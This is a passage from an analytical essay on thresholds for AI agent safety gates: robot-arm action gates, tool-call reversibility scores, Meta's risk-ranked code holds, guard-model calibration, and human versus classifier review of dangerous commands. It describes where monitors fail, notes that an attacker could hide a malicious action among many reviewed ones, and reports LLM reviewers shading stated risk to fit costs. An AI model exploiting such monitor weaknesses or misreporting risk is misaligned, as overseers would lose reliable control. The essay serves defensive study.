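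LEASH applies this score at three points. The task gate checks the user's instruction, the action gate checks each proposed movement or skill, and the commit gate runs just before the arm opens its gripper or pours. Each gate allows a step only if the score is above its threshold, which is 0.5 for the task and action gates and 0.3 for the commit gate. A rejection at the task gate ends the task. A rejection at either of the other gates makes the planner look for another way, such as carrying a cup of water around a laptop instead of over it.

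If the scores were probabilities of safety, these thresholds would imply a strange weighting of harm against needless rejection. A gate without a delay should pass an action if p is below B/(L + B). A threshold of 0.5 would then mean that a harmful action is as bad as a needless rejection. A threshold of 0.3, which is used at the gate that guards irreversible steps, would mean that a needless rejection is more than twice as bad as the harm. Zhu and colleagues don't derive the thresholds this way, so it is more sensible to read them as cutoffs on Jev's own scale. Jev also answers a different question at each gate, so the commit gate isn't necessarily the most lenient of the three.

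The planner receives only the verdict, not the score, so whether a rejected route scored 0.49 or 0.02 doesn't affect the robot's next move.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 92 simulated tasks, run three times each, and on 13 tasks with a physical arm, run once each. People judged the outcomes. "Harm" included situations that would probably have caused damage without intervention, such as moving a knife over someone's hand.

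| Planner | Simulation, without LEASH | Simulation, with LEASH | Physical arm, without LEASH | Physical arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0.0% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 23.1% | 0.0% |
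| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 76.9% | 38.5% |

The harm rate fell for every planner, and the share of runs that ended safely and successfully rose. The zero harm rates for the physical arm are weak evidence, though, because no harm in 13 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 23% by the Wilson formula.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the gates, because LEASH gives the planner a written policy of thirteen safety rules that the planners in the comparison runs didn't have. In simulation, Jev's task gate stopped only about half of the unsafe instructions, yet GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol caused no harm on tasks that were unsafe from the start, because they refused the ones the gate had let through. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the planner is responsible for most of the safety. They didn't test the policy without the gates, because that would have taken thousands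 of additional runs.

The results also don't show whether 0.5 and 0.3 are good thresholds. With the two strongest planners, more than 99.9% of the steps that the action and commit gates approved were safe. But a rejected step never runs, so nobody knows how many of the rejected steps were harmless. Without that number, the designers can't weigh B against L.

In a comparison of two decision models, Jev's task gate stopped about 52% of unsafe instructions, and one built on OpenAI's Decisions API stopped about 20%. The Decisions API gate also blocked more acceptable instructions, which shows that Jev ranked the instructions better. Raising the Decisions API's threshold to catch more unsafe instructions would still block at least as many acceptable ones as before, so it couldn't match Jev with a different threshold.

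### One reversibility score, three policies

Kang and colleagues separate the score from the verdict more cleanly. To score how well an agent could undo a tool call, POLAR uses a hand-written catalogue of the tools and their effects. If another tool exactly reverses the call, the score is the weight, at most 1, that the catalogue's author gave that entry. If the remedy is only partial, POLAR reduces the weight by the share that would be lost. For example, a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 10% give 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A call scores 0 if it uses up something irreplaceable or has an effect outside the system, such as sending an email. A sequence of calls gets the lowest score among its steps.

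Kang and colleagues wrote three policies for turning this score into a verdict:

- The veto policy is the strict one, with the threshold of 0.80. It also refuses any call that has no complete way back.
- The escalation policy searches the user's recent messages for consent, such as "go ahead", when a call has no acceptable way back. If it finds consent, it approves the call. Otherwise it drops the call and asks the user to confirm.
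- The advisory policy never blocks and only writes to a log.

A call to send a certificate by email scores 0 under all three policies. The first blocks it, the second may trigger a question about it, and the third lets it run. A reader therefore can't tell from the score alone how strict the gate is.

The score also takes far fewer values than its range allows. Among 979 sequences that the gate approved, Kang and colleagues found only four scores: 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 would have removed none of them, but raising it to 0.82 would have removed 105 sequences. Four ordered labels would have supported the same verdicts.

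Kang and colleagues report verified results only for the veto policy. Their archived figures for the other two policies conflict with an earlier version of their table, so they withhold the comparison. They tested the veto policy in simulated customer service, scoring how well agents completed their tasks on a scale from 0 to 1. On airline tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.351 to 0.462. But across six models and three kinds of service, average performance rose in only eight of eighteen combinations. On retail tasks, the larger model gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

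The retail losses match what the cost formulas would predict for a gate that ignores B. Customers often want to return or exchange goods, but POLAR scores the calls that do this at 0 because they have effects outside the system. Each refusal may then make the customer's entire task fail, while a question would add one message. The escalation policy looks better suited to such cases, but this is a guess without verified results.

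It is also unclear how much the score contributed to the airline gains. In one variant, Kang and colleagues counted only exact reversals as ways to undo an action. No airline tool has an exact reversal, so the gate refused nearly every call that would have changed something. Task success still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests, so refusing nearly all of these calls raised it about as much as scoring each one. Neither figure measures how much harm the gate prevented.

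### Cutting by rank at Meta

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta ranks code changes by how likely they are to cause a serious failure, using a predicted risk score. During holidays and other sensitive periods, Meta used to stop code changes altogether or restrict them in files that experts had marked as risky. It then switched to holding back only the changes with the highest predicted risk. In the terms used here, the verdict is a delay, since the engineer can wait until the period ends or ask a manager for an exception.

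On weekends, when few engineers are around to fix a failure, Meta holds the riskiest 5% of changes. When a failure would affect users more, it holds the riskiest 10% or 50%, with 50% for times such as Black Friday. Meta thus holds a larger share of changes as L rises, without calculating L.

Abreu and colleagues used past data to measure how many severe faults each level would have caught. The last column below divides each band's share of the faults by its share of the changes.

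| Band of changes | Faults caught if Meta holds everything down to this band | Faults per change, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 3.7 |
| Next 5% | 27.9% | 1.8 |
| Next 40% | 84.6% | 1.4 |
| Safest 50% | 100% | 0.3 |

A team can use these ratios to weigh the harm from faults against the harm from holds when the score only ranks changes. Suppose that one change in 1,000 causes a severe fault on average, that a fault does 1,000 times as much harm as holding a change, and that holding a change always reveals the fault. The pass threshold is then D/L = 0.001. The "next 40%" has a fault rate of about 0.0014, so Meta should hold it. The safest half has a rate of about 0.0003 and can go ahead. If a fault did only 300 times as much harm as a hold, the threshold would be about 0.0033, and only the riskiest 5% would exceed it. The team needs a record of outcomes for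 each band, but not a probability for each change.

By 2026 Meta was also using the score to decide which changes need no human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, RADAR. RADAR uses the score's percentile, so P20 means that only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk qualify. Because a percentile depends only on rank, rescaling the scores without changing their order would not change RADAR's verdicts.

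The risk threshold depends on where a change comes from. Changes by human engineers must fall within P5 by default. Those from most AI tools must fall within P20, and those from approved sets of instructions for Meta's own coding agent, with good safety records, must fall within P50. A change that meets its threshold must also pass fixed rules and a review by a language model. The model has to report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find no sign of risk. An approved change from an AI tool then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

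A percentile threshold limits the share of changes that qualify, but not how dangerous they are. If Meta recalculates the percentiles from current changes and its coding agents start producing riskier ones, half of all changes will still fall within P50. A threshold on a true probability would let fewer through.

At one point Meta relaxed a cutoff from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR now approves 60.3% of eligible changes, but they don't give the earlier rate. They also report that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, that engineers reversed these a third as often as other changes, and that production incidents occurred a fiftieth as often.

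Much of this difference comes from selection, because RADAR picks changes that already look safe. In the 2024 data, from before RADAR existed, the safer half of changes caused 15.4% of severe faults and the riskier half caused 84.6%. The incident rate also covers every change that RADAR reviewed. To judge the move to P50, Meta would need the rate for the changes it affected, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles. Adams and colleagues don't report that rate, and they caution that their comparison doesn't establish cause and effect.

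The cost formulas suggest why Meta might want a looser threshold. Changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and reviewers looked at a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours. Longer queues raise D, and therefore the pass threshold D/L. A change that was worth reviewing when the wait was an hour may not be worth a two-day wait, even though its risk is the same.

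## When a score can be read as a probability

The usual objection to numerical gates is that nobody knows the true chance of harm. A score of 0.37 implies that someone can tell a 37% risk from a 30% risk, while a label such as "medium" implies much less precision. A team can try to test whether the objection holds for a particular gate by recording its scores and the outcomes.

### How to measure calibration

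Few actions receive exactly the same score, so nobody can check directly whether 30% of the actions that score 0.3 do harm. Jessica (2024) points out in *calibration for everyone and every decision maybe* that in practice people settle for approximate calibration and sort the predictions into bins.

Suppose a team tries out a gate on 1,000 actions and lets every action run whatever its score, so that it learns how each one turns out. A reliability table then compares the average score in each bin with the share of actions that did harm:

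| Score | Actions | Average score | Harmful actions | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 800 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 80 | 0.30 | 12 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 35 | 0.70 |

If the gate were calibrated, the average score and the share harmful would match in each row. Here the scores are too high throughout.

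The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number. It averages the gaps and weights each one by the share of actions in its bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |average scoreₘ − share harmfulₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of actions in bin m and N is the total. In the example, this gives 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.15 + 0.04 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0625, or about 6 percentage points.

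Even with an ECE of only 6 points, the gate would get some verdicts wrong. With the values used earlier (L = 100, B = 5 and D = 1), it blocks every action that scores above 0.8. Since 30% of those actions are harmless, blocking has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, compared with 1 for delaying. The designer most needs to know whether actions that score below the pass threshold of 0.01 do harm less than 1% of the time. The table can't show this because the threshold falls inside the lowest bin.

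A perfect ECE doesn't make a gate useful either. If the gate gave every action a score of 0.09, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 90 of the 1,000 actions did harm, but it would treat them all alike. The ICLR blog post *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* makes the general point that a calibrated model gives reliable estimates of average loss but may be of little use for deciding individual cases.

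### How well guard models are calibrated

Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on twelve public collections of user prompts and model responses. A guard model answers with a word, so they took its internal scores for the two possible answers and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then compared the model's confidence in its own label, whether "safe" or "unsafe", with how often that label was right. They left out commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

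None of the nine models was well calibrated. The lowest average expected calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and Liu and colleagues note that anything above 10% usually counts as poor. Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their labels a confidence between 90% and 100%.

The averages also hide large differences. WildGuard, the best model on prompts, had an ECE of 4.4% on one collection and 33.8% on another. Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on one language model's responses and 49.4% on another's. If gates for actions behave the same way, a team that switches agents has to recheck the gate's calibration, even if it hasn't changed the gate.

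On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that the model flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the labels were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 points of the ECE. If both figures follow the usual definitions, most of the calibration error must come from labels that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied. In that case, a correction that lowers confidence would improve calibration on ordinary text but worsen it on jailbreaks.

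These models are at least two years old and judge text, not shell commands or payments, so the percentages are weak evidence about current gates. But calibration varied with the source of the text, which is a reason to test a gate on the actions it will receive.

### Correcting the scale

A designer with a record of outcomes can correct some calibration errors without retraining the model. Temperature scaling converts each probability into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides the result by a constant T, and converts it back. A T above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5. Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked better for responses, while contextual calibration worked better for prompts. Contextual calibration uses content-free inputs to estimate the model's bias toward one label, then removes that bias, so it needs no labelled examples.

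The choice of method matters for the scores in the reliability table above. With T = 3, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73, close to the observed harm rate of 0.70, but 0.05 becomes 0.27, although only 2% of those actions did harm. Subtracting 0.9 from the log odds works much better for most of the table, turning the first four average scores into 0.02, 0.15, 0.29 and 0.49. The top average falls only to 0.89, so the gate would still block actions that it should delay.

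Both corrections keep the actions in the same order. They can move an action across a cost-derived threshold, but they can't correct the ranking if a gate scores harmless actions as riskier than harmful ones.

### When the model knows the costs

Some gates get their number by prompting a general-purpose language model for one. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* found that the tested models' probabilities clustered at 0 and 1, even when an intermediate value was warranted. The stated probability may also depend on more than the evidence. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of mentioning the consequences of a mistake in the prompt.

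Four language models reviewed patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The patches came from 360 problems in Python projects, with one patch per problem that had passed automated tests and one that had failed. The main comparison used 400 of these patches. Each reviewer saw each patch under two prompts, and each time stated a probability that the patch would fail and accepted or rejected it. One prompt said that accepting a failing patch is as bad as rejecting a good one, so the reviewer should reject from a probability of 50%. The other said that accepting a failing patch is ten times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 1/11, about 9.1%. The two prompts were otherwise identical, including a warning or all-clear from a separate monitoring model. Switching prompts should therefore have changed the reviewer's threshold but not its stated probability.

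As a check, Kudum and colleagues also varied something that should change the probability. When they told the reviewers that 10% of patches fail instead of 50%, all four lowered their estimates, by 9 to 24 percentage points on average. But the probabilities also moved when only the cost and the threshold changed:

| Reviewer | Average change in probability (points) | Change beyond ordinary variation (points) | Loss from the reviewer's verdicts | Loss from its high-cost probabilities | Loss from its equal-cost probabilities |
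|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 | 2.0 | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 16.9 | 6.8 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 15.3 | 4.9 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

The first column counts changes in either direction. The second subtracts the variation in answers when a reviewer received the same prompt again. Most of the movement therefore seems to be noise, which is itself a problem for a gate with a threshold at 9%. The remaining effect of the costs is clear for three reviewers, but DeepSeek's 2.0-point effect could be due to chance.

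Worryingly, in a smaller set of matched prompts, DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.5 reported lower probabilities of failure when failures were more expensive, by 7 to 10 points on average. Grok's average barely changed. After an all-clear from the monitoring model, Mistral gave exactly the threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases when the prompt contained the threshold, and in none of the 80 matching cases when it didn't. Kudum and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers copied the number, shifted their estimates toward it, or chose a verdict first and then a probability to fit.

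The last three columns give the loss per problem when accepting a failing patch counts as 10 and rejecting a good one counts as 1. A reviewer that always rejected both patches would have a loss of 1. All four reviewers did worse than that with their own verdicts. GPT-5.5's loss of 3.74 means that it accepted the failing patch on between 27% and 37% of the problems. Its stated probabilities were too low. Misapplying the rule can't be the whole explanation, because 97% of its verdicts agreed with its stated probability and the threshold.

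Applying the same threshold to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt reduced every reviewer's loss by rejecting nearly all the patches. At most 2.25% got through, and no reviewer did better than a rule that rejects every patch.

Kudum and colleagues recommend asking for the probability without mentioning the costs, then applying them in code. Their system did this, and also corrected the reviewer's scores and combined them with the monitoring model's. When the costs were equal, it accepted 58% to 68% of the patches and did better than rejecting everything. When the cost ratio was ten to one, it accepted none.

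Even the best risk scores contained little information. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of failure and the outcome, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, so lower is better. Always answering 0.5 would give a score of 0.25. GPT-5.5 scored 0.222 when it wasn't given the penalties. Such weak evidence doesn't justify accepting a patch when the penalty for a mistake is ten times the penalty for a rejection.

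The experiment is limited because the cost and the threshold always changed together, so either may have caused the shift, and because half the patches failed by design. It is still a reason to be careful with safety-gate prompts that describe the stakes and also ask for a risk estimate. In Ji and colleagues' stress test, words such as "production" made auto mode stricter with both safe and unsafe actions, so mentioning the stakes can evidently push a model's judgment in either direction.

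### Rare harms and missing outcomes

A gate that asks the right question can still lack the data to check the answers. Suppose that n similar actions have run without harm. The highest rate of harm compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes 299 harmless outcomes, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. If one outcome in the record is harmful, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 473 outcomes instead of 299.

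The pass threshold is D/L, so a team needs about 3L/D harmless outcomes to justify passing a type of action. This number grows in proportion to the possible damage. The threshold for the branch deletion was one in 600, so a team would need about 1,800 similar deletions without a loss. For an action that could do a hundred times as much damage, the team would need 180,000. Teams therefore fall furthest short of the evidence they need for the actions that could do the most damage.

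The past actions also have to be comparable to the new ones. A year of harmless branch deletions by one agent is weaker evidence about its successor's deletions than about its own, because the successor may choose different branches.

Test data can also mislead because researchers usually include far more harmful cases than a gate will meet in practice. Suppose a score is calibrated on a set in which half of the actions are harmful, as were half of the patches in Kudum and colleagues' study. If the gate moves to a workplace where only 1 in 100 actions is harmful, and the evidence behind each score is as strong as before, the odds of harm for each score should be divided by 99. An old score of 0.5 then means a 1% chance of harm, and an old score of 0.9 means about 8%. A designer who knows the new rate of harm can make this correction, but that rate is hard to estimate when harm is rare.

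Blocking removes a different part of the record, as it did with the robot arm's rejected steps. Once the gate in the reliability table above blocks every action that scores over 0.8, the bottom row gets no new outcomes. The team might notice that the gate passes too many actions, but outcomes alone can't show that it blocks too many. The record also lacks an outcome when a reviewer rejects a delayed action.

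Teams can recover the missing outcomes by running blocked commands in a disposable copy of the system or by asking experts to judge a random sample. If the harm would be small and reversible, they can also let a small random share of blocked actions through. Kudum and colleagues avoided the problem because they had test results for every patch, including those the reviewers rejected. Payments and emails have no such test, so people can only estimate what a blocked one would have done.

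### What is known about decision models

In the autumn of 2026, several companies began selling models whose main output is a probability. Developers write a question and the permitted answers, and the model returns an answer with a probability. Tom's Hardware's *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market* describes how developers then use the probability in their own "if" statements, which amounts to setting a threshold.

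TypeSafe AI released the first widely used one, Jev, in September. The company says Jev returns its decisions with probabilities and confidence levels, as Kumari reports in *What is Jev?* (2026). OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available on October 22. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) lists three forms of answer. A "predicate" gives the probability that a statement is true, a "choice" picks one of several options, and a "score" turns a set of predefined levels and their probabilities into a number.

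The predicate fits the cost formulas, but the score needs more care because its levels are ordinal. If the score is a weighted average, an action that is equally likely to be low or high risk can get the same number as one that is certainly medium, even if the gate should delay the first and pass the second.

There is little public evidence about how well these models are calibrated. PromptQL's *What Is Jev AI?* states that Jev's confidence is "trained to be calibrated", but PromptQL sells a product that includes Jev, and training a model for calibration doesn't guarantee it on a new task. Neither TypeSafe nor OpenAI appears to have published a reliability table or ECE. UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers* reports that OpenAI's model came eighth and fourteenth on two rankings of decision models, but a developer can't infer from a rank how often a prediction of 0.9 comes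 true. Zhu and colleagues compared Jev with the Decisions API in their robot gates, but they measured which model made better decisions at fixed thresholds, not how well either was calibrated.

Buyers can run the test themselves. Scoring 1,000 past actions, each 2,000 tokens (word fragments) long, costs 20 cents at OpenAI's price of $0.10 per million input tokens. Finding out which of those actions did harm costs more.

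### Whether labels avoid the problem

Using ordered labels only partly avoids the need for a probability. With the costs used above, passing an action makes sense only if its chance of harm is below 1%. A designer who labels all file searches "low risk" and lets them run therefore implicitly claims that fewer than 1% of them cause harm. Supporting that claim from experience takes the same 299 harmless outcomes.

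A category commits the designer to less than a probability does. With these costs, a delay is the right verdict for any chance of harm between 1% and 80%, so a designer can be confident in the verdict with almost no idea of the probability. Some rules don't depend on a probability. For example, a company may forbid its agent to send customer data to outsiders because it promised its customers it wouldn't, and no estimate of the likely damage would change the rule.

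Replacing a number with a label doesn't make a language model's judgment more reliable. For all four reviewers in Kudum and colleagues' experiment, their own accept-or-reject verdicts at the ten-to-one cost led to slightly higher losses than applying the threshold to the probabilities they had stated in the same answers. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that the models would have judged better without being asked for a number.

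A team can also estimate a probability for each label once it has recorded outcomes. If 12 of the 600 actions that a gate labelled "medium" did harm, the best simple estimate for the next "medium" action is 2%, provided that the mix of actions stays the same. Counting outcomes by label produces a reliability table without the average-score column. The team loses only the differences in risk among actions with the same label, and if it has few records, it probably couldn't have estimated those differences anyway.

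### The same dispute over releasing models

AI companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to release a new model. A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold triggers extra precautions once a model can do something dangerous, however likely anyone is to misuse it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Demonstrating that by counting failures alone would take about three billion hours without one. Engineers therefore rely on models of how failures arise, and AI has no comparably mature failure models. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk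 thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates.

An Oxford workshop a year later favoured numerical estimates more strongly. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends basing tiers on estimated likelihood and severity wherever modelling is possible, and calls cybersecurity a promising case because organizations already report many attacks. Where estimates are too uncertain, it recommends defining tiers by scenarios of harm, or by capabilities if that also fails. Sixteen companies had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to set thresholds for severe risks, but they could define these by capabilities, risk estimates or other means. In June 2025, *Risk Tiers* found that most risk management still relied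 on capability evaluations, partly because these are simpler to carry out. By then, a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for risk tiers, but companies and regulators had no common method for drawing the boundaries between them.

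## The middle verdict: delay, ask or review

With the costs used so far, a delay is the right verdict for any chance of harm between 1% and 80%, but only if every delay ends in the right decision. A delay postpones the choice between passing and blocking an action, so its value depends on what happens during the wait.

A designer who adds a middle verdict must therefore also decide who or what resolves the delay, what evidence they look for, how long they have, and what happens to the action if no answer comes. For the branch deletion, a complete rule could have the gate ask the user whether "old branches" includes the copies on the server, show who last worked on each branch and when, and drop the command if no answer comes by the end of the working day. The word "delay" alone specifies none of this, so two gates may both hold the command, but after an hour without an answer one may drop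 it while the other runs it.

### Delay as further sampling

Statistics has a precise model of a useful delay. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out tests in which the tester decides after each observation whether to stop or to collect another. Applied to a gate, the test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1. Each observation multiplies the ratio by

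P(observation if the action is harmful) / P(observation if it is harmless).

Suppose the designer accepts a chance α of blocking a harmless action and a chance β of passing a harmful one. The gate blocks the action once the ratio reaches about (1 − β)/α, passes it once the ratio falls to about β/(1 − α), and keeps sampling in between.

Suppose the agent's list contains several hundred branches and the gate inspects them in random order. If the agent searched for the wrong pattern, half the branches hold work that exists nowhere else. If it searched for the right one, a tenth do, and nobody wants that work any more. A branch with unique work multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a branch without any multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the boundaries are 19.8 and 0.0105.

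| Branch | Unique work | Ratio | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 5.0 | keeps sampling |
| 2 | no | 2.8 | keeps sampling |
| 3 | no | 1.5 | keeps sampling |
| 4 | yes | 7.7 | keeps sampling |
| 5 | yes | 38.6 | blocks |

If eight branches in a row had instead contained no unique work, the ratio would have fallen to 0.009 and the gate would have passed the command.

The ratio can be used to update a probability of harm, though it isn't one itself. If the gate gave the deletion a calibrated 0.3 probability of harm beforehand, the odds were 3 to 7, and eight clean branches reduce the probability to about 0.4%, still above this deletion's threshold of one in 600. A designer who knows the costs could therefore ignore α and β and keep sampling until the probability crosses a threshold based on those costs, which here takes ten clean branches.

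Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average. An unlucky run can still last a long time, so a gate needs a deadline as well as two boundaries. The calculation also assumes that each observation adds independent evidence. Asking the same language model the same question ten times doesn't meet this assumption, though inspecting ten branches comes close.

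### Where delay belongs in the order

Nagata's ordering, pass < delay < block, holds for permissiveness but not for harm. A delayed action may still run, so delay is less permissive than pass and more permissive than block.

An agent that monitors a company's servers might notice someone copying customer records and propose disconnecting the database. If the gate passes the action, the copying stops. If the gate blocks it, the agent can immediately try something else, such as suspending the suspicious account. If the gate holds it, the copying continues until somebody answers.

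If each minute of copying does 1 unit of damage and the second-best route takes five minutes, then B = 5. If disconnecting the database has a 2% chance of doing 100 units of damage itself, the expected loss is 2 from passing the action and 4.9 from blocking it. Waiting ten minutes for a reviewer to answer leads to a loss of about 10, more than either.

The same difficulty arises in choosing what happens when nobody answers. For scripted runs, where nobody can answer, Anthropic at first had auto mode end the whole process after repeated blocks, so the blocked actions never ran. Not running the action is a sensible default for deleting branches, because they can be deleted later. But if an action is meant to stop ongoing damage, not running it may be the most harmful outcome, so a designer needs a default for each type of action rather than one for the whole gate.

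### How carefully people review

Most middle verdicts leave the decision to a person, and the best public evidence on how people handle them comes from coding agents. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts when the company first described auto mode. By August 2026, it put the figure at 97%.

An approval rate doesn't measure how carefully people read the prompts. If 97% of prompts concern harmless commands, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably routine. It contrasts the 3% of prompts that users reject with the 39% of Claude's plans that they reject, but people may reject a plan because they prefer another design. Users' settings are better evidence of impatience. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive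 sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. This share was 61% among developers who closely checked most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. It was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%). The sample isn't representative and the answers are self-reported, but developers have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

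The prompt's content may matter as much as who reads it. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands unread. They suggest that such comparisons give people something concrete to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically, in 31 the prompt was uninformative, and some involved both. Prompts typically show a command but not its effect on files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

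### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured how often people stop a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew it was a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

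The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The two results overlap as follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic reports the 800 and the 6, and the other two numbers follow from the totals. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so they helped least where the classifier failed. They also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

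The study had enough testers to keep sampling error small (the Wilson interval around 13.6% is about 12% to 16%), but its design raises doubts. Anthropic makes the classifier, paid for the study, and published it to justify turning auto mode on by default. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and people in a test environment may reasonably assume that nothing they approve can do damage. Developers who know what a production database holds might check more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's known weakness is misjudging what a vague request permits. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% can be interpreted only alongside a false positive rate from other data.

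Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. A model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

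Even with these reservations, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough to matter. The safest reading is that people who answer a stream of prompts while doing other work miss most of the dangerous ones. A person who receives one well-prepared question a day may not do as badly.

### Fewer questions

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 left the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted a user for all 720, while Auto-review denied 7 and led to only 3 questions. A person with one hour could give five seconds to each of 720 requests or twenty minutes to each of three. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios depend on the environment and on how the sandbox is set up. The drawback of asking less often is that the user never sees the requests that the reviewing agent approved, including any harmful ones.

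*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what happens when a gate sends too many actions to review. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the fiftieth review. In a test on 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones ran when the gate sent everything to review. The lowest share, 42%, ran when the gate sent 64% of the actions. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones that trigger review.

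Turan says that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about people. Judging by Anthropic's testers, the curve seems to have the right direction but start much too high, since they missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

### The catch rate that a delay needs

The cost formulas can show how good a reviewer has to be. Let c be the catch rate, the share of harmful actions sent to the reviewer that the reviewer stops, and assume for the moment that the reviewer approves every harmless action. The expected losses from passing and blocking stay the same, but the expected loss from delaying rises from D to

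D + p · (1 − c) · L.

Delaying beats passing if p is above D/(cL), and it beats blocking if p is below (B − D)/(B + (1 − c)L). Some value of p satisfies both conditions only if

c > D/L + D/B.

With L = 100, B = 5 and D = 1, the catch rate has to exceed 21%.

| Catch rate | Pass below | Delay between | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010 | 0.010 and 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 89% | 0.011 | 0.011 and 0.25 | 0.25 |
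| 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 and 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 13.6% | 0.048 | never | 0.048 |

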